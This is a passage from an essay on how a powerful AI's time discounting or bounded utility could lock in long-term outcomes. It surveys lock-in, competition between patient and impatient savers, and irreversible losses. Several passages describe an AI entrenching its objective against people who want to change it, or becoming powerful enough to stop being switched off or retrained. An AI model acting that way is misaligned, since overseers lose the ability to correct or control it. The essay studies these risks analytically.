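Any of these could be false. If each had an even chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be 1 in 16.

### How a weight could enter a powerful system

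Current training gives little reason to expect that a system will learn such a weight and act on it faithfully. Developers mostly reward language models for good answers, with no discount and no term for population size. GPT-4.1's apparent view of future generations shifted after training on only 6,000 short stories, so further training may change it again.

More plausibly, people themselves would set the weight given to future generations. Suppose a government asks a capable AI to run a national investment fund and copies the 125-year limit from British project appraisal into the fund's charter. The AI would then neglect people living in year 126 just by following its instructions, which is what developers try hardest to make AIs do, even if it had no hidden preference to neglect them.

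### How AI could make an objective last

Past institutions drifted from their founders' aims because members died, successors read the founding documents differently, or rivals took over. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2022) argue that AI with the full range of human abilities could remove all three causes. They argue that it would make it feasible to preserve detailed values exactly and to build institutions that competently pursue them for millions and perhaps trillions of years.

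Their case rests partly on digital error correction. Suppose an institution keeps 15 copies of its objective, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of damage every year, and repairs them annually by majority vote. It loses the objective only if at least eight copies are damaged in the same year. If the copies are damaged independently, the chance of that happening within a trillion years is below one in 100 million. The scheme would not protect against a war that destroyed every copy at once.

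Copying a text doesn't settle what it means in a new situation, so Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could also store whole minds, either AI systems or detailed emulations of human brains, and consult them about hard cases. To survive its rivals, it would need the backing of most of the world's economic and military power. They claim that this would be feasible, not that it is likely, and they assume that developers can make AI systems reliably pursue a chosen goal.

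Lock-in has been controversial even among people who take it seriously. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote a series arguing that this could be the most important century, called lock-in a weak point of that argument in *Weak point in “most important century”* (Cold Takes). At that time, no in-depth technical report supported it. *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* (Forethought), a summary of William MacAskill's paper *Persistent Path-Dependence*, lists further routes to lasting effects, including a global concentration of power, the settlement of space and the first people who never die. MacAskill thinks such mechanisms are fairly likely to appear within our lifetimes, but he is not very confident. Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias) that even a power that dominated the Earth would meet competing alien civilizations in about a billion years. That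 makes "forever" too strong, but a billion years is long enough to matter for this argument.

Discounting affects how hard an agent would try to preserve its objective. An agent that discounts at 1 per cent a year would give up at most about 1/23,000 of the value it expects from a steady future to secure control over everything after year 1,000. But in year 1,000 it will care about the next century as much as it cares about the coming century now, so it would probably keep renewing the protections on its objective. An agent whose objective stops counting value at a fixed date has no reason to protect anything after that date.

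An agent with bounded utility has a stronger motive to entrench itself. Like the agent that refused to take a tiny risk for the sake of 10³⁰ lives, it would give up nearly all growth in population for a little more security, including security against people who want to change its objective.

### What a wrong discount rate could cost

Moorhouse and MacAskill list a wrong discount rate, specifically a wrong rate of pure time preference, among the mistakes that could make a future lose most of its achievable value, even if everyone in it were rich and free. They worry that people would use up resources quickly when slower use would achieve more.

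A footnote in the Forethought essay compares two views that agree about what makes a single year good, but one discounts the years after 2100 by 2 per cent a year. An option would make the next year one unit better and every year from 2250 half a unit worse, for the rest of a million years. According to the footnote, the discounting view would accept this option, but with these figures it would not, because the discounted losses come to about 1.2 units and the gain to about 1. If the losses began in 2265, the discounting view would accept the option, even though the undiscounted loss would be about 500,000 times the gain.

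The example supports the claim that a discounting civilization would lose most achievable value if pure time preference is a mistake and the civilization had many options like this one. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they don't mean to assume which answers are right. It is also uncertain how many such options exist, and Bennett and colleagues dispute the real case that Moorhouse and MacAskill offer, computing now instead of in a colder universe.

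Moorhouse and MacAskill also explain why success elsewhere might not make up for the error. If the value of a future is the product of several factors, one very low factor makes the whole value low. They give six factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which average 0.78 but have a product of only 0.02. If the factors were added instead, the same flaw would reduce the value much less.

### Revision and competition

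Objectives currently change often. The United States changed its official discount rate twice within 15 months, and developers regularly replace their models. People can keep revising an AI system's objectives as long as they can switch it off or retrain it. MONA and POST are meant to protect that ability, but people would lose it if a system became powerful enough to stop them.

Competition could limit the effect of a mistaken objective even if nobody revised it. Ramsey ended his 1928 paper on saving by predicting that, if people discount at different rates, society would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

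Suppose capital earns 5 per cent a year, and one household discounts the future at 1 per cent a year and another at 4 per cent. Both save at first, and the return falls as capital accumulates. Once the return is below 4 per cent, the impatient household prefers to spend its wealth. The patient household keeps saving until the return reaches 1 per cent, and by then it owns all the capital.

Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, confirmed the prediction for an economy in a steady state where nobody can borrow. The most patient household owns all the capital, and the others live on their wages. Truman Bewley showed in 1982 that impatient households do worse if they can borrow against future wages, because they eventually consume nothing. By their own weights they have not made a mistake, since they preferred to spend early.

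Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, prove that if time runs continuously, the most patient household owns all the capital after some finite time, whatever the starting distribution. This can fail when time moves in steps. Every household except the most patient still runs out of capital again and again, but in one known example an impatient household keeps rebuilding its wealth, and in another the most patient household also runs out repeatedly.

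Wages protect the impatient in these models, but AI could remove that protection. Trammell and Patel (2025) argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that extra capital has so far tended to lower returns and raise wages, which limited accumulation. Once machines can do all the work, returns need not fall, and nearly everything would eventually belong to those who save and invest most. Suppose capital always earns 5 per cent, nobody earns wages and welfare is logarithmic. Wealth then grows at the return minus the owner's discount rate, so an owner who discounts at 1 per cent grows 4 per cent richer each year, while one who discounts at 4 per cent grows 1 per cent richer. If they start equal, the patient owner is 20 times as rich after one century and about 3 million times as rich after five centuries.

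Selection for patience may also work through families. Stefanski and Trew (2019) cite evidence that patient people have more children and that children resemble their parents in patience. They use this to help explain why the return on safe assets has fallen over millennia.

These results count against the idea that a steeply discounting AI would keep control for long. They do not show that later people would be well treated, because the models reward patient saving, not concern for others. At the extreme, an owner with a discount rate of zero in the last example would save everything and spend nothing on anyone.

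Competition also affects agents with bounded utility differently from agents that discount. Suppose agents can repeatedly make a bet with a 60 per cent chance of doubling the stake and a 40 per cent chance of losing it. An agent whose utility is proportional to its wealth stakes everything each time, and has about one chance in 27,000 of surviving 20 rounds. An agent with utility 1 − exp(−w/K), where w is its wealth and K is a constant, stakes about a fifth of K however rich it becomes, so it is more likely to survive but falls behind others as the economy grows. An agent with logarithmic utility stakes a fifth of its wealth every time and outgrows both in the long run. Repeated risk therefore reduces the influence of bounded agents slowly, and usually ruins agents that maximise an unbounded total much faster.

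### When patience does not win

Ramsey's prediction depends on secure property and on every saver earning the same return. Progressive taxes change the second condition. Suppose capital earns 5 per cent before tax, and the tax on the next dollar of income is 80 per cent for a large owner and 20 per cent for a small one. Their after-tax returns are then 1 and 4 per cent. If those are also the rates at which they discount the future, neither adds to their wealth or runs it down. *Progressive taxation and income inequality in dynamic competitive equilibrium* (Sarte, 1997) proves that impatient people can keep a lasting share of income in this way, and finds that more progressive taxes can go with more inequality.

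Population growth can have a similar effect. *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (Bouché and Pakhnin, 2025) models an economy in which new people keep arriving without wealth and existing people do not plan for them. Depending on the case, either only the most patient people own capital or less patient people own some as well. A government can move the economy from the first situation to the second by issuing debt, taxing wages or subsidising capital.

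Trammell and Patel add that wars and spendthrift heirs have often broken up fortunes. They think AI could create a world stable enough to end such shocks, and that only a global, highly progressive tax on capital would then prevent extreme inequality. If they are right, the stability that preserves an objective would also strengthen the advantage of patience.

A power that discounts the future heavily can gain an advantage by threatening war. If a war would destroy everything that two powers with steady incomes own, a power that discounts at 1 per cent a year would value its loss at 100 years' income, while one that discounts at 10 per cent would value its loss at only about 10 years' income. The less patient power can therefore threaten war more credibly and demand a share of the other's wealth. The models leave out this possibility.

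Early seizure of resources is the most serious exception. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that whoever first takes the unowned resources of the solar system could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent superiority, because those resources could provide a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that star systems may be easier to defend than to attack, so the first wave of settlers could keep almost everything. Such a race rewards speed and tolerance for risk. In the earlier settlement example, the agent that discounted at 1 per cent launched after seven years and the undiscounted agent after 260, so the impatient agent could claim the stars before the other launched.

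### Errors that later people can and cannot undo

A number in a revisable objective is easy to correct, but the correction can't undo what the agent has already done. If an AI kept the population at 1 billion for two centuries when 10 billion could have lived equally well, a later government could let it grow again. On the total view, 18 billion centuries of life would still have been lost. If adding happy people has no value, nothing would have gone wrong. Spent fuel, extinct species, the loss of stars to other claimants and human extinction can't be reversed, whichever view is correct.

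To compare the three devices, suppose a civilization has logarithmic welfare and lives on a stock that doesn't regrow, and people correct the AI's objective after 50 years. During those years, the agent with bounded utility in the last row refuses to settle other stars because of a small risk of disaster.

| Objective | What people would notice | What they could not recover |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 per year | Consumption falls by 1 per cent a year | 39 per cent of the stock |
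| Fixed horizon of 100 years | Steady consumption until the stock runs out in year 100 | 50 per cent of the stock |
| Bound on total utility | Nothing unusual | One part in 100 million of the reachable galaxies, and the lives that settlers would have had |

Any objective would have used some of the stock, so the first two losses are not entirely due to error. An AI with a finite horizon destroys resources fastest near the end of that horizon, and in a fishery that recovers quickly, nobody would see a warning until the last few years. Discounting causes a visible decline, but each generation may take the smaller stock it inherits as normal.

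The quickest irreversible harm could come from haste or from a bad gamble. The discounting agent in the settlement example accepted a 13 per cent risk of extinction. If people survived, they would prosper and see no reason to question its objective. An agent whose utility function has a maximum but no minimum could do worse, since it can prefer extinction to a small risk of a terrible future.

If a bound on an agent's utility only makes it too cautious about expanding, later people have plenty of time to correct this, but they may never think to. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a future could lose most of its potential value without making its inhabitants discontented, because few people feel their society would be better if it were larger. They add that a civilization could design its descendants to be satisfied with a mediocre world. People who run short of fish will ask what happened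 to the stock, but a small, comfortable society has no similar shortage to make people question its size.
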